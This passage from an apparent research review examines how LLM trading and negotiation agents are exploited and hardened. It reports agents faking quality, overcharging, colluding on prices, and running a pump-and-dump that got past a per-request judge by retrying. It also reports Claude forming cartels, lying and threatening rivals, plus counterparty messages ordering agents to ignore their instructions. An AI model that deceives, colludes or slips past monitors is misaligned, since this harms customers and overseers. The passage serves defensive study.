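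Deployed trading agents meet few of these conditions. A buyer does not see its supplier's other deals, and an opponent whose instructions come from an automated search is unlikely to use a strategy that anyone has listed in advance. Wang and colleagues' counterparty, for instance, invented official notices. An exploiter also has no reason to follow the same procedure as its target. Kang extends the theory to payoffs that each agent must discover for itself, but keeps the other conditions much the same.

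Even if the conditions held, reaching equilibrium would not make an agent secure. In the splitting game, it is an equilibrium for B to accept 30, which leaves B with nothing, and mutual defection counts as a success in Kang's test. The result is reassuring about how predictable such markets would be, but a principal cannot use it to work out what share its agent will get.

### Exploiting weak opponents at almost no risk

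A more direct form of protection limits how much an agent can lose by learning. In zero-sum games, a safe strategy guarantees the security level but may earn nothing from a weak opponent. Ganzfried and Sandholm earlier showed how a player could depart from the safe strategy without risking more than its security level, but they did not guarantee how much it would gain. Müller and colleagues prove that a player can, in expectation, do at most one unit worse than the safe strategy over the whole of play and still make gains from a weak opponent that grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

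The method mixes the safe strategy with a no-regret learner. The learner starts with a very small weight, so it can do little damage before there is evidence in its favor. Whenever the safe strategy appears from the record to be performing much worse than some alternative, the method doubles the learner's weight and restarts it.

The gains may take a long time to appear. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose a player gets 1 penalty point for a loss, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a win, and the opponent always plays rock. Over 10,000 rounds, always playing paper would give 5,000 fewer penalty points than the safe strategy. But the bounds in the proof allow the method to get about 8,000 more points than always playing paper, so they guarantee no gain. Over a million rounds, they guarantee roughly three quarters of the possible 500,000-point gain. The method may well learn faster in practice,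 and it did well in the small games that Müller and colleagues tried.

The safe strategy must also play every action with some minimum probability, because the player sees only the result of the action it took. Müller and colleagues cite a proof that, without this minimum, the player cannot have both a constant limit on losses and low regret towards all other actions. If the safe strategy uses only some of the actions, the player can apply the method to those, but may miss the best reply. The gains are also guaranteed only against an opponent that does not adapt to the player.

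The limit on losses holds even though trade is not zero-sum. It applies to any safe strategy with enough variety, so a firm could in principle use its current pricing policy as its safe strategy if that policy already varies its prices. A shop that always charges the same price would have to start trying others before it could use the method. Few suppliers trade with one agent often enough for the guaranteed gains to matter. The limit also compares the agent with its old policy against the same sequence of offers, so it does not count losses that occur because a supplier knows the agent is learning and makes worse offers.

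## Deception, collusion and shared weaknesses in markets of agents

So far the target agent has mostly faced one counterparty at a time. Markets contain many agents and many counterparties, and an agent that holds up well against every counterparty it meets can still belong to a market that serves its principal badly. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) argues that many safety properties of individuals do not carry over to groups, and that a group may have dangerous abilities that none of its members has alone. Economists have long known examples of this from human markets.

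### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a used-car market in which sellers know which cars are bad and buyers do not. Suppose half the used laptops in a town are good and half are faulty.

| | Worth to its owner | Worth to a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Good laptop | 80 | 100 |
| Faulty laptop | 20 | 40 |

A buyer who cannot tell good laptops from faulty ones will pay at most 70, the average of their values to the buyer, 100 and 40. No owner of a good laptop will sell for 70, so only faulty ones come up for sale. Once buyers realise this, they pay at most 40. The good laptops go unsold, and each missed sale forfeits a possible gain of 20.

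No agent in this example makes a mistake. The sellers refuse to sell at a loss and the buyers refuse to overpay, so every agent has zero exploitability relative to its outside option. The loss arises because an honest seller cannot prove that its laptop is good, and better bargaining by either side would not change that.

### Sellers who can fake quality

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a simulated marketplace called TruthMarketTwin to study how LLM agents behave when quality is hidden. They presented the paper, *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Each seller chose what quality to produce and what quality to advertise, and the price depended only on the advertisement.

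| What the seller makes and advertises | Seller's profit per item | Buyer's gain per item |
|---|---|---|
| high quality, advertised honestly | $4 | $4 |
| low quality, advertised honestly | $1 | $1 |
| low quality, advertised as high | $6 | −$4 |

Buyers learned a good's true quality after paying and could leave a good or bad rating. In a second version of the market, sellers could also back a claim of high quality with a warrant, a deposit of $8. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and received the deposit if the claim was false. If buyers challenge a fake with probability *p*, the seller expects to earn 6 − 8*p* dollars from it, which is less than the $4 it would earn honestly when *p* exceeds one quarter. An honest seller gets its deposit back, so the warrant costs it nothing.

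The table gives averages over five runs of each version.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Items sold | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Fakes sold | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

With warrants, the share of fakes fell from about 13% to 3%, and both sides earned more because the sellers made more high-quality goods.

When Lei and colleagues probed the sellers' intentions in the market with ratings only, every seller planned to take advantage of the final rounds, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it. About 63% were interested in shedding a bad record by returning under a new identity. The sellers still cheated much less than was profitable. With a production budget of $18 a round, a seller could make nine fakes and earn $54, or four genuine high-quality items and earn $16. The average seller earned about $12.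 A seller that had practised for profit, like Wang and colleagues' counterparty, would presumably cheat far more often, so the 13% is a poor guide to how much fraud such a market could suffer.

The comparison also puts ratings at a disadvantage. The buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer, so no seller lost a sale because of a bad rating. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that ratings would affect profits only if demand were scarce. The experiment is better evidence that a deposit deters fraud than that ratings do not.

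They also sent the sellers messages about higher platform fees, personal debts or a price war. With warrants, sellers who were told about fees or debts sold zero or one fake per run. Those told about a price war sold 8.0 per run, only slightly fewer than the 9.8 with ratings alone. Lei and colleagues suggest that squeezed margins make honesty less attractive, but the platform fixed all prices, so the price war existed only in the messages and margins never changed. The result may also be due to chance, since there were five runs and they differed widely.

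### Experts who diagnose the problem and sell the cure

Buyers in TruthMarketTwin learn what they bought, but a driver who pays for a new gearbox may never find out whether the car needed one. Economists call such services credence goods. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated a market for them, using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for both buyers and sellers.

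Four experts competed for four customers. Each customer was equally likely to have a big problem, which cost an expert 6 to solve, or a small one, which cost 2. A customer got a value of 10 from a solved problem and 1.6 from staying away. Only the experts could tell which problem a customer had. An expert could give the cheap treatment to a customer with a big problem, leaving it unsolved, or give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

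When the market lasted one round and had no rules against fraud, customers stayed away from experts with default instructions, so trade stopped. A liability rule, which obliged experts to solve the problem, brought every customer back. Over 16 rounds without such a rule, the experts cut their prices until most customers bought. But experts with default instructions, and those told to maximise their own payoff, gave the cheap treatment in 87% to 100% of cases with a big problem.

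The customers seemed to look at prices and ignore what those prices gave the expert a reason to do. One version of the market made experts charge for the treatment they had actually given. There, experts with default instructions asked on average 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. Subtracting costs, they earned 2 on the cheap one and 1 on the expensive one, so it paid to give everybody the cheap one. A customer who worked this out would expect 10 half of the time, minus the price of 4, which comes to 1 and is worse than staying away. Every customer bought. When the prices were 5 and 9, an expert earned 3 either way and had no reason to cheat, yet no customer bought. (Those experts planned to cheat anyway, so the customers were lucky.)

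Reputation had opposite effects depending on a sentence in the experts' instructions. In the repeated market without any rules, when experts were told to maximise their own payoff, the four customers earned a total of $160 over 16 rounds if they could not recognise the experts and $55 if they could. They would have earned $102 by staying out of the market. With default instructions, recognition raised the customers' total from $103 to $184. The simulation is based on a laboratory experiment with people by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in which reputation consistently reduced overcharging. A marketplace operator therefore cannot assume that a reputation system that worked on people will also work on agents, though the evidence comes from one model and customers never saw each other's experiences.

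Experts told to care about fairness, or about the total payoff of both sides, hardly ever gave too little treatment. But the customer's principal does not write these instructions. Experts who pursued the total payoff also lost money in most versions of the market, which means few firms would choose to deploy them.

### Why high prices can be stable

Sellers can also harm buyers without lying. In the simplest Bertrand pricing game, several firms sell the same product, each sets a price, and the cheapest gets all the customers. Suppose four firms pay 10 for each unit, and 100 customers will each pay up to 20 for one. If all four firms charge 20 and share the customers equally, each makes a profit of 25 × 10 = 250. A firm that charges 19.99 instead sells to all 100 and makes 999. Its rivals have the same reason to undercut it, so when the game is played only once, the price ends up close to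 10.

Repeating the game can change this. Suppose that the other three respond to any price cut by charging 10 from then on. A firm that cuts its price earns 999 once and nothing afterwards, while a firm that keeps charging 20 has earned 1,000 after four rounds. If there is always a probability δ of another round, keeping the price up earns 250 / (1 − δ) on average. This is at least as good as cutting when δ is 3/4 or more. With *n* firms the condition becomes

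δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*,

which is 2/3 for three firms and 7/8 for eight. Collusion should therefore get harder as the number of sellers grows.

When the condition holds, high prices are a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The customers pay 1,000 more per round than they would at a price of 10, but the equilibrium survives because each customer can only pay or go without. An agent buying for one of them could pass every robustness test described so far, since it never pays more than the product is worth and no message has deceived it, yet it still gets a poor share.

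### Pricing agents that collude

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first showed that LLM agents reach such prices on their own. They adapted an experiment by Calvano and colleagues, in which simpler pricing programs learned to collude only after long training. In the main test, two GPT-4 agents set prices over 300 rounds. The agents saw both prices and their own sales but could not communicate. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest collusion.

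The products differed slightly, so a cheaper seller gained customers without winning all of them. Each unit cost 1. Under the experiment's demand formula, the competitive price, meaning the equilibrium of a single round, is about 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.93. Agents whose instructions mentioned that lower prices usually bring more sales charged 1.69 on average. Those whose instructions repeatedly stressed profit charged more, sometimes more than the monopolist would. When Fish and colleagues reran the profit-focused version in 2026 with the much newer GPT-5.2, the average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

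Each agent wrote plans for its next round, and many of the plans that mentioned price wars advised against starting one. To test whether this mattered, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an early round and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Prices then rose substantially, so concern about price wars is at least part of the cause of the high prices. The agents also responded to a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices over several rounds, and to a rise by raising them. Their response to cuts is a milder form of the punishment in the example with four firms.

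Anthropic reported a larger test in August 2026, in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price of 10 and each sought its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on price floors by round 3. In the first round, one agent wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which niche. After Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents used a public board of listings to match each other's prices to the penny.

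The explicit agreements are stronger evidence of collusion than the identical prices, which could also result from fierce competition. Anthropic does not give the price level at which the agents settled. But its interpretation fits what Fish and colleagues measured in sellers that could not communicate, and *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that sellers drifted into high prices without communicating.

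Changing the instructions does not reliably prevent collusion. Huang and colleagues found that warnings against collusion were often not enough when it stayed profitable and nothing in the environment enforced them. When Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, the average price hardly moved, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their plans. That instruction should have made collusion harder, because a firm that cares little about later rounds has less to fear from punishment.

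Whether collusion counts as a security failure depends on the principal. It costs a buyer money, and the buyer's agent can do little except find another seller, while a seller profits unless a regulator detects it. Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official who warned companies in 2026 that saying "The model did it" is not compliance.

Making an agent harder to exploit may make collusion worse. Anderson reports that in Vending Bench Arena, where agents run competing vending businesses, Claude formed illegal cartels, lied, threatened rivals and refused refunds. Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to help the model resist adversarial agents and partly to training on business tasks. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both kinds of training out of Claude Opus 4.8, but because both were left out together, this does not show which was responsible.

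### Manipulation spread over many trades

A cartel is visible in its prices, but other schemes are harder to detect because each step looks like normal business. In a pump-and-dump, for example, someone buys up an asset, talks up its price, and sells to the people who believed the talk.

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Says Yes*, tested whether a check on each transaction can stop this. Ten agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, traded cryptocurrencies on a simulated exchange for 72 rounds. They also exchanged messages and issued their own tokens. In half of the eight runs, another language model judged each financial request before it reached the exchange. The judge could allow, flag or block a request, but flagged requests still went through. Messages did not pass through the judge.

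One run contained a scheme around a token called MOON:

| Round | Event | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A wealthy agent creates MOON, keeps 35 million tokens and privately asks a promoter to create excitement | flag |
| 2 | The promoter buys some, publicly predicts a three- to fivefold rise, and privately plans to sell in round 5 | flag |
| 2 | A small trader buys 1.8 million tokens and cites the promoter's analysis | allow |
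| 3 | The creator and the promoter try to sell, and both announce that they have sold | block, twice |
| 49–52 | The creator tries to sell four more times | block, each time |
| 53 | The creator tries again, and its holding falls to zero | flag |

The small trader's purchase is suspicious only to someone who knows why it happened. The judge saw only the request, some of the agent's memory and up to five of that agent's own earlier messages, not the promoter's message or the private plan behind it. In the four runs with a judge, it blocked 46% of the requests it classed as part of a pump-and-dump, but only 11% of those it classed as coordinated manipulation. Coordination involves several agents, so any one request shows less of it.

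Repeated attempts weaken such a check further. If a judge blocks each attempt with probability 0.46 and its verdicts are independent, it blocks all five of five attempts only about 2% of the time. The verdicts on MOON were evidently not independent, since the creator failed four times in a row, but the creator needed only one lapse to succeed.

The scheme came from the agents' instructions, which told the creator to launch a token, recruit the promoter and plan an exit, and gave MOON as an example of a name. The experiment also does not show that anyone lost money. The small trader sold half of its tokens in round 3 and finished that round with slightly more cash than it had before buying. Li and colleagues did not test a judge that sees everyone's messages, so their experiment shows the limits of judging requests one at a time but not how much a wider view would help.

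Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, examined whether an agent would learn to manipulate a market without being told to. He used reinforcement learning to train a trader in a simulated stock market that replayed real orders from the Nasdaq exchange. The trader controlled one number that set how many shares to buy or sell and another that set the tone of a social media post, which the language model Llama 3.2 then wrote. Its only goal was to maximise its reward, and it had no information about what either number did. A second trader read the posts and bought or sold according to their overall mood.

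When the posts reached the second trader, the first trader's average profit rose by 50%, from about $533 to $803 a day. Byrd concludes that the first trader had learned to manipulate the second, but his figures make this less certain. The second trader's average loss grew by only about $2.50 a day, so nearly all of the extra $270 must have come from elsewhere in the market or from luck. Luck is a serious possibility because there were 20 runs for each of the nine stocks, and the standard deviation exceeded $1,000 for most stocks. The second trader also followed a fixed rule, so it could not learn to distrust the posts. The experiment illustrates how an agent could learn to manipulate others by trial and error, but it is weak evidence that this one did.

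### Copies of one model

All the markets described here ran entirely or mostly on copies of a single model, and many real agents also share a model. Copies with similar instructions tend to act alike. Anthropic found that when 30 agents started work on the same software project at the same time, 18 chose the same name for their code branch. In another run, agents that shared a computing system checked it for free capacity so often that it received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117.

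Similarity does not always help agents collude. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards.

In Erlei and Meub's market, with default instructions and no reputation, an LLM expert who attracted any customers served three of the four on average, compared with about 1.5 in the experiment with people. Part of this is sensible, since customers who see the same prices may well choose the same cheap expert. But those experts were also cheating almost everyone they could, so the customers were making the same mistake. Fraud also varied less among the LLM experts. Human experts gave too little treatment in 73% of cases with a big problem, while GPT-5.1 did so nearly always or hardly ever, depending on its instructions.

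Shared weaknesses make it more likely that many agents fail at once, even when the average loss stays the same. Suppose each model has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw. If 100 shops use 100 unrelated models, about five will have a flaw. If they all use the same model, there is a 95% chance that none has a flaw and a 5% chance that all 100 do. A shop cannot detect this difference by testing only its own agent.

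They also make it more profitable to search for an exploit. In the earlier calculation for the splitting game, a counterparty that practised on live agents needed about 540 deals with GPT-OSS-120B to recover the cost of its search. Few customers deal with one shop that often. But if the exploit works on every copy, the counterparty can recover that cost with one deal at each of 540 shops, and each shop sees only a single bad deal. If the exploit works on half of the copies and gains nothing extra from the rest, the counterparty needs about 1,080 shops.

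The evidence that exploits transfer between agents is strongest for identical copies. In Wang and colleagues' final test, each episode used a fresh copy of the target. In the splitting game, the learned instructions worked on every copy of GPT-OSS-120B but not on every copy of GPT-5.2, so exploits can transfer unreliably even between identical copies.

Exploits seem to transfer partially between different models. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's best emails still worked in most cases on other companies' models, while the buyer trained in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate* kept only part of its advantage against an unfamiliar seller. None of the three experiments tested two shops that use the same model with different instructions, costs and price limits, which fall somewhere between these cases. Anthropic expects agents to vary more in real use than in its tests, because their contexts will differ.

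A second agent that checks the first may share its weaknesses, as Seymour Cash did in Anthropic's shop. Anderson recommends always running monitors on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from another family. The results for emails suggest that this would stop some exploits but let many others through.

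## Training and instructing agents to resist

A monitor that runs on a different model may stop some exploits. A firm can also try to change the agent's own instructions or training so that known exploits stop working, which security researchers call hardening. New instructions need almost no resources and take effect at once. Training requires access to the model's weights and far more computing power, but it can change behavior that instructions don't change.

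### Rules drawn from the worst deals

Wang and colleagues tried instructing all six of their targets to resist. They selected episodes with the practised counterparty in which the target had lost money or, in the auction, the counterparty had earned at least 25. The target model read these transcripts and summarised its own recurring mistakes as a short list of rules. They then put the rules before the target's original instructions and had it play the same counterparty again.

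The table shows the target's average surplus in the splitting game. The first column is 40 minus the counterparty's average, which assumes that all those negotiations ended in a deal.

| Target | Unpractised counterparty | Practised counterparty | Practised counterparty, after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.5 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.0 | −24.45 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 18.5 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
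| GLM-4.6 | 18.0 | −15.25 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 18.75 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.75 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

After the repair, none of the six lost money on average, and the same was true in the chip trade and the joint project. In the auction, the counterparty no longer earned 25 or more in any episode.

An equal split would have given each target 20, but every target earned less than 10. The narrow published confidence intervals suggest that Qwen3-32B earned exactly 5 in all 20 episodes, taking 35 units each time and leaving the counterparty 65. They also suggest that MiniMax-M2.5 accepted 31 or 32 units in nearly every episode. The rules mostly raised the minimum these agents would accept from far below their cost to just above it, which turned losing deals into deals with a poor share.

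A one-line instruction never to accept less than 30 would also have prevented every loss in this game, if the model had obeyed it. Wang and colleagues do not compare their rules with such an instruction, so it is unclear how much the transcripts contributed. Their intervals for the improvement also leave out the variation in results before the repair. GPT-5.2 had alternated between no deal and a heavy loss, so its gain of 22.4 has a margin of error of about 5 either way rather than the reported 1.6, though the improvement is still clear.

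A more serious limitation is that the counterparty in the main test had practised only against the unrepaired agent. In Go, a similar repair to KataGo stopped one attack but not a slight variant of it. Wang and colleagues mention "preliminary evidence", without giving figures, that the repaired agents also do well against newly optimised counterparties in most settings, while a minority of cases need further rounds of repair.

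They also report no test against honest counterparties. The repaired agents may have become better at judging claims or just more stubborn, and a test against a lying opponent can't distinguish the two. A shop would soon notice the difference, because some of the people who tell its agent about a rule are right, and a stubborn agent would reject their claims too.

A firm using this method on live deals should have a person read the rules first, because the model that writes them also reads the counterparty's messages. In this experiment, those messages included orders to ignore all other instructions. A counterparty that knew about the procedure could try to plant a false lesson.

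### Training on the final price

Reinforcement learning can use the result of a negotiation directly, without anyone writing down what the agent did wrong. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, whose trained buyer has so far appeared here as a danger to sellers, also shows how a firm might train an agent of its own. If the buyer's budget is *B*, the seller's cost is *C* and they agree on a price *P*, the buyer's reward is

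(*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|,

limited to the range from −1 to 1. With a budget of 80 and a cost of 40, a price of 50 earns 0.75. No deal earns 0, and an offer above the budget ends the negotiation with a reward of −1. If the budget is 40 and the cost is 80, no price suits both sides. The software stops the seller from going below its cost, so the buyer does best to walk away.

The model plays the same negotiation several times, and the training method compares the runs with each other:

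advantage = (reward − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If four runs receive rewards of 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, their advantages are about 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. Training makes the replies in the first two runs more likely and those in the last two less likely. Over thousands of negotiations, phrases and offers that tend to lower the price become more common.

After training on 802 products, the buyer bargained over 128 new ones. The seller was either neutral or had instructions to beg desperately, to insult and threaten the buyer, or to refuse nearly every offer. The table gives average rewards.

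| Buyer | Neutral seller | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, 30 billion weights | 0.766 | 0.695 | 0.499 | 0.117 |
| The same model before training | 0.013 | −0.017 | −0.158 | −0.369 |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning | 0.402 | 0.380 | 0.126 | −0.001 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, 1 trillion weights | 0.342 | 0.290 | 0.067 | −0.069 |

The trained buyer did best against every kind of seller, including against models many times its size. It is less clear whether it became more resistant. Begging lowered its reward by 0.07 and GPT-5.4's by only 0.02, so there is little sign that GPT-5.4 gave in out of sympathy, as the study suggests frontier models do. Insults lowered both buyers' rewards by about 0.27. The unyielding seller lowered the trained buyer's reward by 0.65, the largest drop in the table. The trained buyer did better under pressure mainly because it was a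 much better bargainer even without pressure.

The hostile sellers also followed fixed instructions, and none had practised against this buyer. The clearest security gain is that the buyer offered more than its budget in only 0.10% of negotiations after training, down from 10.35% before.

### When the reward treats a loss like a refusal

Bergemann and colleagues had less success with a different reward. They trained two open models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in the kind of price bargaining with hidden limits that they had used to compare frontier models. The models first learned to imitate transcripts of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself, then learned by reinforcement from negotiations with GPT-4.1.

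Imitation roughly doubled the share of the gain that the models kept in completed deals, but it usually made them close fewer deals. When a profitable price existed, the larger model closed 97.3% of its sales to GPT-4.1 before imitation and 49.3% after. Sellers trained this way kept at most 68% of the gain in any price bracket, so the larger model captured at most about 34% of the total available gain, compared with 38% before training. It had learned to hold out for a better price, but it lost enough sales that its owner would have been slightly worse off.

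Reinforcement learning then raised its deal rate to 99.0%, but its share of the gain fell back to 40.2%, almost exactly where it started. Bergemann and colleagues trace this to the part of the reward that depends on the outcome. The table compares it with the reward for the trained buyer.

| Outcome | Reward in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate* | Outcome reward in Bergemann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
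| Profitable deal | share of the gain | share of the gain |
| No deal | 0 | 0 |
| Losing deal | negative, down to −1 | 0 |

Under the reward in the last column, a seller that accepts a loss scores the same as one that sensibly walks away, while any profitable deal, however poor, scores more than refusing. The model can therefore learn to close every deal without losing reward. When no price suited both sides, the smaller model accepted a losing price as a seller in 4.0% of negotiations with GPT-4.1 before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4.0% after reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the rate was 6.5% against o3-mini, an OpenAI model it had not negotiated with in training. The larger model's rate stayed at or below 0.25% throughout.

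Bergemann and colleagues recommend an explicit penalty for losing deals. The trained buyer's results support this, since it almost stopped making offers above budget within the first few rounds of training. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show that the penalty alone caused the difference in results.

### Attack and defence in turns

In both experiments, the training opponent never changed. Bergemann and colleagues chose a fixed opponent because a changing one makes it harder to tell which behaviour earned the reward, and because two models that learn together can develop strange habits. The drawback is that the agent learns to handle only that opponent. Wang and colleagues instead propose a repeating cycle in which a developer trains the agent against the current counterparty, optimises a new counterparty against the improved agent, and measures the damage.

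Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, froze the trained buyer from *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate* and trained a seller of the same size against three copies of it with different budgets. The seller could send only a limited number of messages, so it could not bargain at length with every buyer. At first it offered to sell below cost in about a quarter of the episodes, but within 12 training steps it had almost stopped doing so.

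In its completed deals after 72 steps, the seller captured about 68% of the margin between its cost and the list price, up from roughly 5% at the start. About 97% of its deals went to the buyer with the highest budget, which it had to identify from the bidding. So a buyer that had learned to exploit one seller was profitable for another. Unlike the buyer's first opponent, however, this seller could choose among three customers, one of whom could always pay the full list price. The experiment also stopped before the buyers could respond.

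If each side keeps learning the best reply to what the other is doing now, the two may cycle through the same strategies. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. If the defender starts with rock, the attacker learns paper, the defender then learns scissors, the attacker learns rock, and the cycle continues.

| Step | Who trains | Defender plays | Attacker plays | Defender's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
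| 1 | attacker | rock | paper | loses |
| 2 | defender | scissors | paper | wins |
| 3 | attacker | scissors | rock | loses |
| 4 | defender | paper | rock | wins |
| 5 | attacker | paper | scissors | loses |
| 6 | defender | rock | scissors | wins |
| 7 | attacker | rock | paper | loses |

Each round of training succeeds completely against the current opponent, but step 7 is the same as step 1. The defender never becomes harder to beat for an opponent who knows its strategy.

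Something similar could happen with deadlines in trade. If an agent believes every deadline, counterparties invent them, so training teaches the agent to ignore deadlines. Counterparties then gain nothing by inventing deadlines and stop doing it, which leaves only real ones. An agent that ignores real deadlines loses good deals, so training teaches it to believe deadlines again.

### Training against a population

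One remedy is to keep the old opponents. Researchers at DeepMind introduced a general version in 2017 under the name policy-space response oracles. "Policy" here means a strategy, and an "oracle" is any procedure that finds a good reply to a given opponent, such as reinforcement learning or a search over instructions. The method has four steps:

1. Keep a collection of strategies for each side.
2. Play every strategy of one side against every strategy of the other, and record the average payoffs in a table.
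3. Treat the table as a small game and compute an equilibrium, which tells each side how often to use each of its strategies.
4. Train a new strategy for each side against the other side's mix, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

The process ends when the oracle finds nothing that does better against the mix. In rock-paper-scissors, it takes only two additions:

| Collection on both sides | Equilibrium mix | Best reply | What the best reply earns per round |
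|---|---|---|---|
| rock | always rock | paper | 1 |
| rock, paper | always paper | scissors | 1 |
| rock, paper, scissors | each a third of the time | none better than a draw | 0 |

The first two rows look the same as in alternating training, but in the third the defender still has rock and paper in its collection and can mix all three. A trading agent trained this way would have to handle old and new tricks at once, so it could not forget how to deal with fake deadlines just because the latest counterparty doesn't use them.

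The method handles cycling well, but its search may stop only because the oracle was too weak to find the next trick. This is a greater risk in negotiation than in rock-paper-scissors, which has only three moves, because a negotiator can write anything. Even in Go, KataGo was still vulnerable to a new adversary after nine rounds of attack and defence.

In trade, unlike in zero-sum games, a method that searches for equilibria may settle on one that is bad for the principal, such as accepting 30 in the splitting game. The training results may show no sign of the problem. Developers would need to check the agent's share separately, or choose the mix in step 3 by some other rule.

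None of the bargaining experiments described here follows the whole procedure. Bergemann and colleagues suggest training the agent against several models or earlier versions of itself, but did not try either.

### A simulated city with misleading directions

*CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) repeated the cycle of play and training ten times, though with directions rather than prices. It placed 150 travellers and 100 touts in a simplified map of New York City. The travellers wanted to reach an address without passing certain billboards, while the touts wanted to steer them past the billboards to earn advertising revenue. Nobody could see who was a tout, so a traveller had to decide whose directions to follow.

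All the agents started as copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. After each simulation, the researchers labelled examples of behaviour as desirable or undesirable, had a larger model generate more of them, and trained the agents on the result. The travellers learned to avoid the billboards, while the touts adapted to the travellers' remaining weaknesses.

The share of travellers who reached their destination rose from 46.0% (69 of 150) before training to 57.3% (86 of 150) in the tenth round. A traveller who passed a billboard on the way still counts as a success, so this rise is weaker evidence of resistance than it seems. The difference would be on the edge of statistical significance for a single comparison, and the tenth round was the best of ten.

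Exposure to billboards is a more direct measure. Even in the eighth round, when exposure was lowest, 70.7% of the travellers passed at least one. Sinha and colleagues also scored each traveller, adding 1 for reaching the destination and subtracting 1 for passing a billboard and a little for a long route. The average score was negative in every round, so the penalties outweighed the points for reaching the destination.

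The travellers looked much safer when judged by their immediate reactions. In every round, they declined more than 90% of the touts' suggestions on the next move. But 84.6% of those who at first turned down a bad suggestion ended up misled anyway. Sinha and colleagues describe travellers who were confused by conflicting advice, or who corrected one wrong turn and then drifted towards a billboard. A test that counts refusals of single messages would have missed most of these failures.

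Travellers who met one tout passed a billboard in 56.6% of cases, and those who met several did so in 94.8%. Persistence probably explains part of the gap, but a traveller who is already lost also wanders for longer, so it meets more touts and passes more billboards regardless of what the touts say.

Travellers could also get honest directions from each other. In later rounds they followed these directions more often, while their resistance to the touts stayed high. This is the most encouraging result because it shows that they had learned, to some extent, to tell honest advice from the touts' advice, instead of just becoming more suspicious of everyone.

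### Lost deals and honest customers

Training that includes only attackers would give an agent no reason to make this distinction. Suppose that a counterparty makes a claim the agent cannot check. If the claim is true, the deal will bring the agent 20. If it is false, the agent will lose 25. Refusing brings nothing. When a share *h* of counterparties is honest, an agent that believes them all earns on average

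20*h* − 25(1 − *h*),

which is positive only if *h* is above 5/9, or about 56%. If half of the counterparties in training are attackers, believing them loses 2.5 per deal and the agent learns to refuse. Put this agent in a shop where 99% of customers are honest, and it gives up 19.55 per customer. An agent trained only on honest customers would make the opposite mistake.

Matching the training mix to today's customers is only a partial solution. Dishonest counterparties seek out trusting agents, so a mix that is right when the firm deploys the agent may be wrong a few months later. It is better to train the agent to use whatever evidence separates honest claims from false ones, as the travellers in the simulated city had begun to do.

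A tougher agent loses deals even without any deception. When the trained buyer from *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate* faced GPT-5.4 as the seller, it closed 75.0% of the negotiations in which a deal made sense, while GPT-5.4 closed 91.4% as the buyer. The trained buyer still earned more. The study reports 0.408 as both its average reward and its share in completed deals, but the two cannot be equal if a quarter of the deals fail. Even if 0.408 is only its share in completed deals, its average reward was about 0.31, compared with at most 0.18 for GPT-5.4.

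This works well for the buyer, and nothing in the buyer's reward would discourage it. The sellers sold less often and got a smaller share when they did. If two firms both trained their agents this way, many more of their negotiations might fail.

### How hard should an agent bargain?

Rewards that depend only on price also take no account of honesty. In one negotiation, the trained buyer had a budget of $56 but offered $30, said "I can go no higher," and got the item at that price. The seller trained by Liu and colleagues told two buyers that it could not go below $34.99, when its cost was $18.75. Human negotiators often bluff like this, and many people would not call it fraud. But the agents would have earned the same reward if they had reached the same prices by inventing a law or forging a document, so a developer cannot rely on the training to limit them to ordinary bluffing.

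An agent trained to be tough on adversaries may also be tough on other parties. Anthropic partly blamed training against adversarial agents for Claude forming cartels in a simulated market.

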